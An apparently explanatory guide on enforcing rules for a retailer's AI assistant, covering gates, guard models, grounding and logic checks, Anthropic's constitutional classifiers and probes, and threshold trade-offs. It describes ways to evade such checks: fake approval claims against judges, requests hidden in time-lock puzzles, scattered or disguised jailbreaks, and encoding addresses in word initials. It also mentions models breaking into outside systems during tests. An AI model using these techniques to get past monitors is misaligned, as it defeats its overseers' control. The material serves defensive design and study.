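Ray also gives a reason to keep such rules simple. A retailer with dozens of rules will want a way to find the ones that do nothing. But if the rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can always work out whether a set of rules would ever block anything. This can always be worked out when totals only rise and each rule compares a total with a fixed number, as the daily cap does.

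### The confirmation that may never come

Suppose the gate allows a refund and no confirmation follows. After an hour, or even a week, nobody can say that the assistant has broken the fifth rule, because the confirmation could still go out. Ray uses nearly the same rule to show what a gate can't do. A transparent gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation may follow, and if none does, the gate can't reverse the payment.

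Schneider observed that a promise that nobody will wait forever for a resource isn't a safety property, but becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows that a monitor still can't always enforce such a deadline, because it can prevent some actions but only observe others, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login, but it can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, because the breach happens when the clock ticks, and it can't stop the clock. With a deadline of one hour, the retailer's software could detect a missing confirmation as soon as the hour was up and alert someone, but it couldn't prevent the breach.

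Another approach is to delay the payment. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), prove that monitors able to withhold actions and release them later can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Such a monitor would hold the refund until the model had written the confirmation, then release both. But the retailer's model writes its confirmation only after it learns that the payment succeeded, so the monitor would have to report success to the model before the payment was made. If the bank then rejected the payment, the customer would have confirmation of a refund she never got. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, noting that a monitor can't fake sending an email, wait for the reply and then undo the sending, because nobody can reply to an email they haven't received.

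Doshi and colleagues propose a stricter rule for their calendar assistant, requiring it to email every attendee immediately after each change to an event. The retailer's gate could apply the same idea by blocking every other tool call until the model sends the confirmation, but the model could still end its turn without sending it.

It is better to give this job to the refund software than to the model. The software can record the payment and queue a standard confirmation in the same step, try again if the mail server is down, and put any message still unsent after an hour on a staff member's list. Some emails will still fail to arrive, as they did long before online shops had AI assistants.

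### Rules that need a judge

One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the recipient against the list, but deciding whether the email contains personal data requires interpretation, which Ray leaves to a fallible judge, usually another AI model. The theorem still applies, but only relative to the judge's answers, so if the judge is wrong, the gate will enforce the wrong answer.

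An attacker can also influence the judge. Ray added a 16-token claim of an administrator's prior approval to a set of harmful instructions, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. The instructions were short and judged out of context, so the figures don't predict how a classifier would perform on the retailer's replies. Still, they suggest that the retailer should leave as little as possible for a classifier to decide.

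A permission can stop most failures involving personal data. In one of Hong and colleagues' checks, the software confirmed that a ticket belonged to the user before the agent could cancel it. The retailer's order lookup can similarly take the customer's identity from her login and return only her own orders, even if the model requests someone else's. The classifier then has to handle only the remaining personal data, such as the gift recipient's address or a neighbour's name in a delivery note.

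It is harder to write code that ensures the refund policy is stated correctly. Hong and colleagues found that their fixed checks couldn't enforce bans on making things up, or rules about tone, following a set procedure and common sense. Rewording a rule can sometimes make it enforceable. For example, they suggest replacing "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" with a block on the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that version, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who types "I'd like some compensation, please".

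A less awkward option for the retailer is to have the software add the shop's refund policy paragraph, word for word, whenever the assistant approves or declines a refund. The model will still answer general questions in its own words, so a classifier has to compare those answers with the policy.

Most rules may take less work to enforce. Hong and colleagues looked at rules for an airline's customer service, a voice assistant in a car and a medical records system, and judged that fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. For the airline, which is the closest of the three to a shop, the figure was 42 of 51. The share is only a rough guide, because an AI model wrote the medical rules and the other two sets came from benchmarks. It also gives every rule equal weight, and the rules that fixed checks can't enforce could easily be the ones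 that matter most to a company's customers.

Misleading customers to please them is a different kind of problem. Schneider pointed out that some policies depend on what would have happened in other runs of a program. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on whether its output would have changed if the secret had been different. Flattery is similar. If the assistant tells a customer that the €90 pan is worth the money, someone checking for flattery would need to know what it would have told a customer who hoped to hear that the €45 pan was good enough.

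A check on a single conversation doesn't have that information, but a tester can get it by asking the same question twice and expressing a different hope each time. The retailer can do this before it chooses a model and again whenever the supplier changes the model. Baracaldo finds no mechanism that reliably prevents sycophancy. Activation steering, one current method, adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs, but this only makes flattery less likely. A retailer that uses a model through a supplier's service usually can't use this method because it has no access to those signals.

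### How hard filtering can get

The classifiers in the table face a more fundamental objection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The speed condition is realistic, since few companies would pay for a filter as expensive as the model it guards.

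The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time unless one knows a secret. Take a number *n* that is the product of two primes, and compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which is the remainder after dividing *r*^(2^*t*) by *n*. The slow way is to start with *r* and square it *t* times, taking the remainder each time. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. For example, let *n* be 77, *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. Ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide the exponent, 1,024, by 6 × 10 and keep the remainder, 4. Then 2⁴ gives 16 immediately. With very large primes and a large *t*, the gap between the two methods becomes enormous.

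An attacker uses the shortcut to create a key and encrypts a harmful request with it. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking message. A program that generates text makes many random choices between words, and the attacker can let the hidden data determine those choices. The model in the proof recovers the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the key it can't distinguish the message from any other.

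Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, and this one holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. In their setting, the harm in a reply is hidden behind a puzzle that the filter can't solve in time.

Both results assume that suitable time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard type of assumption in cryptography. A more serious objection is that the model in the proof is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. The researchers accept this, but reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016 a thief used one that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but the retailer can't learn from it how often a particular classifier will fail on the model it has bought.

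The researchers conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The proofs partly support this conclusion for general harm, where nobody can list the bad outcomes in advance. It is too broad for ordinary business rules because, as Ball and colleagues note, output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. A refund that breaks the daily cap is easy to recognise. An attacker might hide a request for €520 so well that no input check could find it, but to pay the money the model still has to write a tool call containing the amount, which the gate checks.

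An attacker has more ways to extract personal data. A model under an attacker's influence could spell out another customer's address in the first letters of the words in a reply about saucepans, and an output classifier might well let it through. The permission on the order lookup would prevent this, because the model would never receive the address.

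## Build the checks on text going in and coming out

Permissions and fixed rules can't answer questions about what a text means, such as whether a reply gives away a neighbour's name or gets the refund policy wrong. Several kinds of check can, but they differ greatly in speed. Matching a pattern takes far less than a thousandth of a second, while a large model can take more than a second to judge one reply. The retailer should run the fast checks on everything and use the slower ones only where the fast ones fail.

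### Patterns and personal-data detectors

The cheapest check is a pattern that matches text of a certain shape. One pattern finds anything that looks like an email address. Another finds runs of 16 digits, which might be card numbers. A checksum then removes most of the accidental matches. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total for a real card is a multiple of 10. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit passes, so about one in ten of the courier's tracking numbers will still look like a card number if they also have 16 digits.

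Names and postal addresses have no fixed format, so personal-data detectors also use a small trained model that labels words as names or places. A reply that confirms delivery to the customer's own address contains personal data but isn't a breach, whereas one that reveals her neighbour's address is. The retailer's output check can tell the two apart by comparing any address it finds with the order record and flagging only addresses that don't match.

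A pattern misses whatever its author didn't anticipate, such as a card number spelled out in words. It is still worth running on every message, because it costs almost nothing and anyone can work out why it flagged something. Independent figures for personal-data detectors are hard to find. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) mentions one comparison that covers them, but a guardrail vendor published it and ranked its own products at the top of most categories. A retailer would learn more by running a detector on a few hundred of its own old messages.

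### Small classifiers

The retailer might train a small classifier to catch replies that promise a voucher, however the model words the promise. The classifier costs little to run, but the labelled examples are expensive to collect. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a much larger model that works from a written policy. Few shops have that many examples of improper voucher promises. If the shop starts offering vouchers in December, some of the labels become wrong, and someone has to correct them and retrain the classifier.

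Companies can use ready-made classifiers for problems that many of them share, and the best ones for prompt injection work well. Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on two public collections of injected instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the injections and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless texts. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, although the researchers had asked those models to look for harm rather than injections.

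Dedicated jailbreak detectors did much worse. Each flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests that the researchers had made to look like jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. The detectors seem to react to the form of an attack more than to its purpose. That would be a serious fault in a general chatbot. A kitchen shop might not mind, because the 81.9% applies only to requests that look like jailbreaks, and few of its customers send those.

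### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that judges a conversation instead of taking part in it. An early one, Meta's Llama Guard (2023), sorted prompts and replies into six categories of harm. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that includes many later guard models, lists about 14,000 training examples for Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026).

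Llama Guard is the best-known guard model, but it is no longer the best choice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guard models, including its own. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, scored below the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on every test and below its own predecessor on most.

Such comparisons usually report a score called F1:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of violations caught, *FP* the number of harmless texts flagged and *FN* the number of violations missed. A perfect guard scores 1. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 averaged over ten collections of prompts. The paper's own model scored 0.886, the largest Qwen3Guard 0.852 and the smallest 0.825, so a tenfold increase in size added less than 0.03. Scores differed more between collections. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 1 on one collection of harmful prompts written for testing, but only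 0.617 on ToxicChat, which consists of messages that real people sent to a chatbot and looks more like a retailer's traffic.

Waibl and colleagues have no guard model to sell, and they tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models that they simply asked to judge the text. These were three of the best at detecting harmful content:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Seconds per check |
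|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13–0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general-purpose | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72–0.76 |
| Ministral 3B, general-purpose | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43–0.44 |

The three guards catch about the same share, so the choice between them depends on speed and false alarms. A guard that raised no false alarms in the test could still raise some in use. The test had 300 harmless requests, all of them clearly harmless, and a guard that wrongly flags 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. The retailer would notice a 1% false-alarm rate, because nearly all of its messages are harmless.

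The same researchers also found that a test can easily overstate a system's performance. In their first run, a Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system, on examples that another Mistral model had partly written. After they paraphrased those examples, its score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

Long conversations take more computation to check. A guard that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns in total, which is 55 for a ten-turn conversation. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained three guard models on a plain list of the user's messages, which cut the text per conversation by about 94%. With one list format, Qwen3Guard's detection of attacks rose from 54.9% to 93.8%, while Llama Guard's fell from 75.1% to 24.1%. A guard can also raise its detection rate by flagging more of everything, so Qwen3Guard's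 gain may be less impressive than it looks. Llama Guard's drop is a good reason to retest a guard after any change to its input format. This method can't check outputs, because it leaves out the assistant's replies.

### Guard models that work from a written policy

The standard categories of harm don't include promising a customer a voucher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, checks text against a policy the deployer provides. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, explains how to call the model. The policy becomes the system message, the model reasons about the text, and its reply ends in a one-word verdict. The retailer can change the check by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends the model where labelled examples are scarce and where a good, explainable verdict matters more than speed.

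These models apply long policies unreliably. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of about 16 rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set 54.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when the policy also contained exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% on the same three tests.

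Naming the exact set is a strict test. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, independently, would get all 16 right only about half the time. A shop that only wants to know whether to hold back a reply doesn't need the full set. But the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and exceptions are common in real policies. The retailer's 30-day limit, for example, has an exception for goods that arrived damaged.

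The remedy is to ask about one rule at a time, together with the exceptions that apply to it. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%, close to GPT-5.5's 51.5% under the same conditions. However, checking sixteen rules this way takes sixteen runs. *Jev-Guard* (2026) avoids most of those runs by first picking the relevant policy from a tree and then judging the text against it, which takes 240 milliseconds on average. Its makers report that it picks the right policy 93.1% of the time; when it picks the wrong one, it judges the text by the wrong rules.

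### Comparing an answer with its sources

Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "You can return the mixer within 60 days, and we'll pay the postage." An ordinary guard model will pass this sentence because it is polite and harmless. A grounding check compares it with the documents that should support it.

The check splits the reply into separate claims, finds the passage closest to each one, and has a model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The claim of 60 days contradicts the shop's policy, which allows 30. The policy doesn't mention postage, so the second claim has no support, although it may be true. The retailer has to decide which unsupported claims to flag. If it flags them all, it will also flag the remark that cast iron is heavy. It can sensibly compromise by requiring support only for claims about policy, prices, stock and orders.

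A reply can pass this check and still mislead. If the policy page is out of date, a faithful answer repeats the old rule. A reply can also leave out a condition. The policy fully supports "You can have a refund on the mixer", but that reply doesn't tell the customer that a €240 refund needs a staff member's approval. The check itself can be wrong, because the model that compares the passages can miss a "not" or an "unless".

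### Checking an answer by logic

The most demanding check encodes the policy as formulas and tests an answer against them. Let *d* mean that the goods arrived damaged, *n* the number of days before they came back, and *e* that the customer is eligible for a refund. The central rule is then

*e* ⇔ (*d* or *n* ≤ 30)

A customer returns a damaged mixer on day 40, and the assistant replies that she is too late. A language model translates the exchange into *d* = true, *n* = 40 and *e* = false. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas. Here it finds none that satisfy the rule, the facts and the claim together, so the reply contradicts the policy.

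To confirm a correct reply, the solver checks whether the claim could be false given the rule and the facts. If it couldn't, the claim must follow. Sometimes the rule and the facts allow both the claim and its opposite. For example, if the customer never mentioned whether the mixer arrived damaged, *d* is unknown, and on day 40 she may or may not be eligible. The result identifies the missing fact, so the assistant can ask her about it.

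The solver doesn't make mistakes about the formulas it receives, but a language model translates the text into those formulas and can get them wrong. If the model turns "there's a chip in the enamel" into *d* = false, the solver will derive the wrong verdict. Somebody also has to encode the policy and keep it current, which includes deciding what phrases such as "reasonable wear" mean. For three refund rules this is too much work, and pasting in the shop's standard paragraph is safer. A solver makes more sense for an insurer with hundreds of conditions that affect one another.

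### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a large text check in commercial use. The check guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution" of written rules, which allow college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid help in making certain restricted chemicals. Language models write examples of allowed and forbidden text for each rule, and the classifier learns from them. This method solves the retailer's problem of having too few examples, and the retailer could use it for voucher promises.

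Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers, from 2025, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That version also increased computation by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Changing the rules means repeating the process. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Claude Fable 5 to exempt harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in testing. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the 85% figure doesn't measure how many more it now misses.

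#### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past both. They scattered a forbidden request through innocent-looking text, or they had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Ordinary replies can also be hard to judge without the question. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless when a customer asks about gift wrapping, but not when the customer wants a refund after 90 days.

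The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and reply together every few tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model writes. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as before, but the checks cost 50% more to run.

#### What a cascade costs

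Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier scores everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive stage *c*₂, and the cheap stage escalates a share *s*, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

In the first cascade, the cheap stage cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average. Halving its cost would reduce the total to 0.27, while halving the escalated share would reduce it only to 0.38.

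A false alarm in the first stage leads to a little extra computation rather than a refusal, so its threshold can be low. It also has to be low, because the second stage never checks what the first stage lets through.

The retailer may not need any of this. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 cost $0.95 per thousand replies checked. At that price, checking 40,000 replies a month would cost $38, less than an hour of an engineer's time. Speed is a better reason for a small shop to use a cascade, since GPT-5.2 took 1.1 seconds to check each reply.

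#### The probe

Because the first stage used most of the compute, Anthropic looked for a replacement that needed almost no extra compute. As a model processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a score *z* that should be high when the conversation is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how many operations this takes per token. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

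A simple probe makes too many mistakes. Averaging its score over 16 consecutive tokens during training keeps one odd word from raising an alarm by itself. In live use, a running average does the same and needs only one stored number.

The other change deals with labels. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Two conversations may begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one of them turn to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, although there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers instead weighted the training error at each position *t* by

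*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(*z* / τ)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates. If three positions score −4, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. In a harmful conversation, the innocent opening then hardly counts against the probe. In a harmless one, nearly all the weight falls on the highest score, so training heavily penalises even one confident false alarm. That suits a check that can cut off a reply the moment it fires.

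The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than that classifier did, and the attackers hadn't been trying to fool a probe. The probe makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. When it flags one, the second classifier scores it too, and the verdict depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

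The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the whole system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The earlier cascade used 43%, which gives the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Deployers can copy the cascade, but they usually can't use a probe or activation steering unless they run an open model on their own machines. *PGuard* (2026) calls checks such as probes "native" guardrails and calls those that run a separate model "external".

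#### How well the system held up

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these kinds of weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
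|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computation the earlier checks used. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses.

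The evidence on security is thinner. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. If the attempts were independent and vulnerabilities turned up at the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but one success is too few to measure it precisely. The protected model also changed between versions.

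The bounty hunters weren't the strongest attackers either. They found no strategy that beat the two-stage cascade on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's results don't rule out that experts could do the same to it. The test also covered only one subject, so a retailer can't use it to predict how the design would perform on refund fraud.

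The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. It counts all flagged traffic, including any requests that deserved a refusal. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% it published for the first version in 2025. The drop is about a third relative to the 0.073% in the table, and the cascade without a probe refused less.

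### What to do with a flag

A score has no effect until the software acts on it. The simplest response is to block, which suits requests that deserve no answer. The customer then gets a fixed message, which should include another way to reach the shop in case the request was honest. If the check stops a reply while it is appearing on the screen, the customer has already read part of it, so a shop worried about false promises should hold each reply until the check has finished.

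Redaction removes the offending part and lets the rest through. It works well for card numbers and addresses, because it is clear where they start and end, but badly for a misstated policy, where deleting a clause may leave a sentence that is wrong in a different way.

For those replies, the software can ask the model again and include the reason for the flag. Each new draft takes another run and another check, and adds another opportunity for the check to miss a violation. If the model keeps producing violations and the check misses 5% of them, the chance that one gets through within three drafts is about 14%. A reasonable limit is one retry, followed by a fixed message if the new draft is also flagged.

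Referring the case to a person is the slowest response, but it is the best one when a mistake either way would be serious, as with a threat of self-harm or a disputed refund. At five minutes each, 400 referrals a month take 33 hours of staff time, so whether the shop can afford them depends largely on how often the check is wrong.

A developer can also have a weaker model answer flagged requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Users generally prefer an answer from a good model to a refusal, so Anthropic could use very broad classifiers. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The protection comes from the weaker model's limits. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with these classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on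 cybersecurity tests.

This would be the wrong remedy for the retailer. A weaker model knows less about viruses, but it is no better at refusing an improper refund and may be easier to persuade.

Anthropic has since adjusted the scheme. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2, biology requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Neither answers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied.

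The company had planned to hide one kind of intervention. Its system card said that the model would "limit effectiveness" on certain requests about developing advanced AI, without notifying the user. According to Willison, Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made those interventions visible too. A hidden downgrade is worse for a deployer than a refusal, because the deployer pays for poor answers and can't find out why they are poor.

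A retailer that builds on Fable has to handle flagged requests itself. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically when a request is flagged, but its API does so only if the deployer sets it up. Otherwise, the API returns a success code and a field giving the reason it stopped, so software that checks only for error codes could show the customer an empty reply. The classifiers also inspect everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a product review full of alarming biology could block an ordinary shopping conversation through no fault of the customer.

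## Set the thresholds and keep them right after launch

Every check that scores text needs a threshold, and as long as the check sometimes errs, any threshold trades missed violations against false blocks.

### The curve that limits every rule

Suppose the retailer's classifier for voucher promises sorts replies into four bands, and staff have labelled enough old replies to know how each kind is distributed across the bands.

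| Band | Share of violations | Share of acceptable replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| Suspicious | 25% | 0.9% | 28 |
| Unclear | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Ordinary | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

Blocking only the top band misses 40% of violations and blocks 0.1% of acceptable replies. Blocking the top two misses 15% and wrongly blocks 1%, and blocking the top three misses 5% and wrongly blocks 10%. The retailer can also choose a point in between by blocking only part of a band. For example, if it blocks the top two bands and a random half of the third, it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 5.5%. Blocking the first and third bands but not the second misses 30% and wrongly blocks 9.1%, which is worse on both counts than blocking the top two.

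The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, generalizes this. The ratio in the last column is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a piece of evidence comes with a violation than with acceptable text. Among all rules with a miss rate of at most β, a rule that blocks the highest ratios first has the lowest false-block rate. Plotting that lowest rate for every β gives a curve, and Ray points out that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can get below it.

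The limit depends on what information the retailer has. With only one classifier's score, it can't do better than that score's curve. A second classifier that reads the same reply may do better, because the first one probably didn't use everything in the text. But even a perfect classifier would need the customer's record to tell whether "Yes, you'll get €20 off next time" is a false promise, because the shop may really have offered that customer €20.

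Extra information helps only if the check can use it. Ray tested 123 pairs in which the action and the instruction were identical, and only the instruction's source differed: the user or a tool's output. Without the source, a judge can rank only half the pairs correctly, by chance. When Ray supplied the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

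### Choosing a point on the curve

The curve gives the available choices, and the harm from each kind of error decides between them. Let *p* be the probability that a reply breaks the policy, *M* the harm from missing a violation and *F* the harm from a false block. Blocking does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the check should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. That threshold is right even if most of what the check blocks is harmless.

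In September 2026, for example, Anthropic accepted more false alarms from the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, which had matched or beaten Claude Mythos 5.1 on the company's cybersecurity tests. In the model's system card, Anthropic announced "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works to reduce false alarms. The safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Claude Opus 5, so they forbid nothing new.

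In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes such a margin. The company deliberately has its classifiers trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin includes what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols for research, and plainly benign requests, such as debugging. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a trick that slightly lowers a request's score may get an attacker help with something in the margin, but not with building an exploit.

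The same post reports that in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. But the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, even though Anthropic had found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Companies can narrow a wide margin as their classifiers improve. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the classifiers on that model, which was released before Opus 5.5, triggered on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, down from 42%. Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one kind by increasing the other.

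For Anthropic, a miss could help someone attack a power grid, and a false block often means an answer from a weaker model. The retailer's worst miss is an embarrassing promise or a leaked address, and each false block may lose it a sale, so copying Anthropic's margin would be a mistake for most of its work.

### Why most alarms can be false

A service might handle 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 break the policy. Its check catches 85 of them. With a false-block rate of 0.05%, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers flagged, the check also raises about 500 false alarms, so 15% of its 585 alarms are real. A cruder check that catches the same 85 with a false-block rate of 9% raises about 90,000 false alarms, and only 0.1% of its alarms are real.

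In general, if a share π of traffic breaks the policy, the check catches a share *d* of that, and its false-block rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

When violations are this rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching all 100 violations instead of 85 would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the first check's alarms would take about 49 hours of work a day, and reviewing the second's would take about 7,500.

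"Accuracy" is a nearly worthless figure here. A check that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of these exchanges.

The retailer's refund gate has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each month it stops 19 of the 20 improper refunds and about 400 proper ones, so fewer than 5% of the refunds it stops are improper. Staff who handle these cases should expect an honest customer, and the message to the customer shouldn't accuse her of anything.

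Cases of Anthropic's models breaking into outside systems during tests were much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for them across roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found four incidents, one for every 2.3 million flags. The first stage only had to narrow the search, so the other flags aren't really errors. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of the four incidents. It missed the other because it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Changing a threshold can't fix this kind of miss, because the check never receives the text.

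### What a second check adds

Suppose the service adds a second check that also misses 15% of violations, and blocks an exchange if either check flags it. A violation now gets through only if both checks miss it. If their errors are independent, 15% × 15% = 2.25% of violations get through, or about two a day instead of 15. If both checks miss exactly the same violations, the combined miss rate stays at 15%.

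False blocks accumulate because either check can cause one. Two checks with false-block rates of 0.05% each produce between 500 and 1,000 false blocks a day, and close to 1,000 if their errors are independent. With close to 1,000 false blocks a day, only about 9% of all blocks are correct. Requiring both checks to agree before blocking reduces false blocks but misses more violations, almost 28% of them if the checks are independent.

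How independent the errors really are is something a company has to measure. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several checks on 560 agent actions that deserved blocking:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

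Yang also expresses this as the number of independent checks a pair is worth, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical individual miss rate. The two language models are worth about 1.3 independent checks, and the mixed pair is worth about 2.

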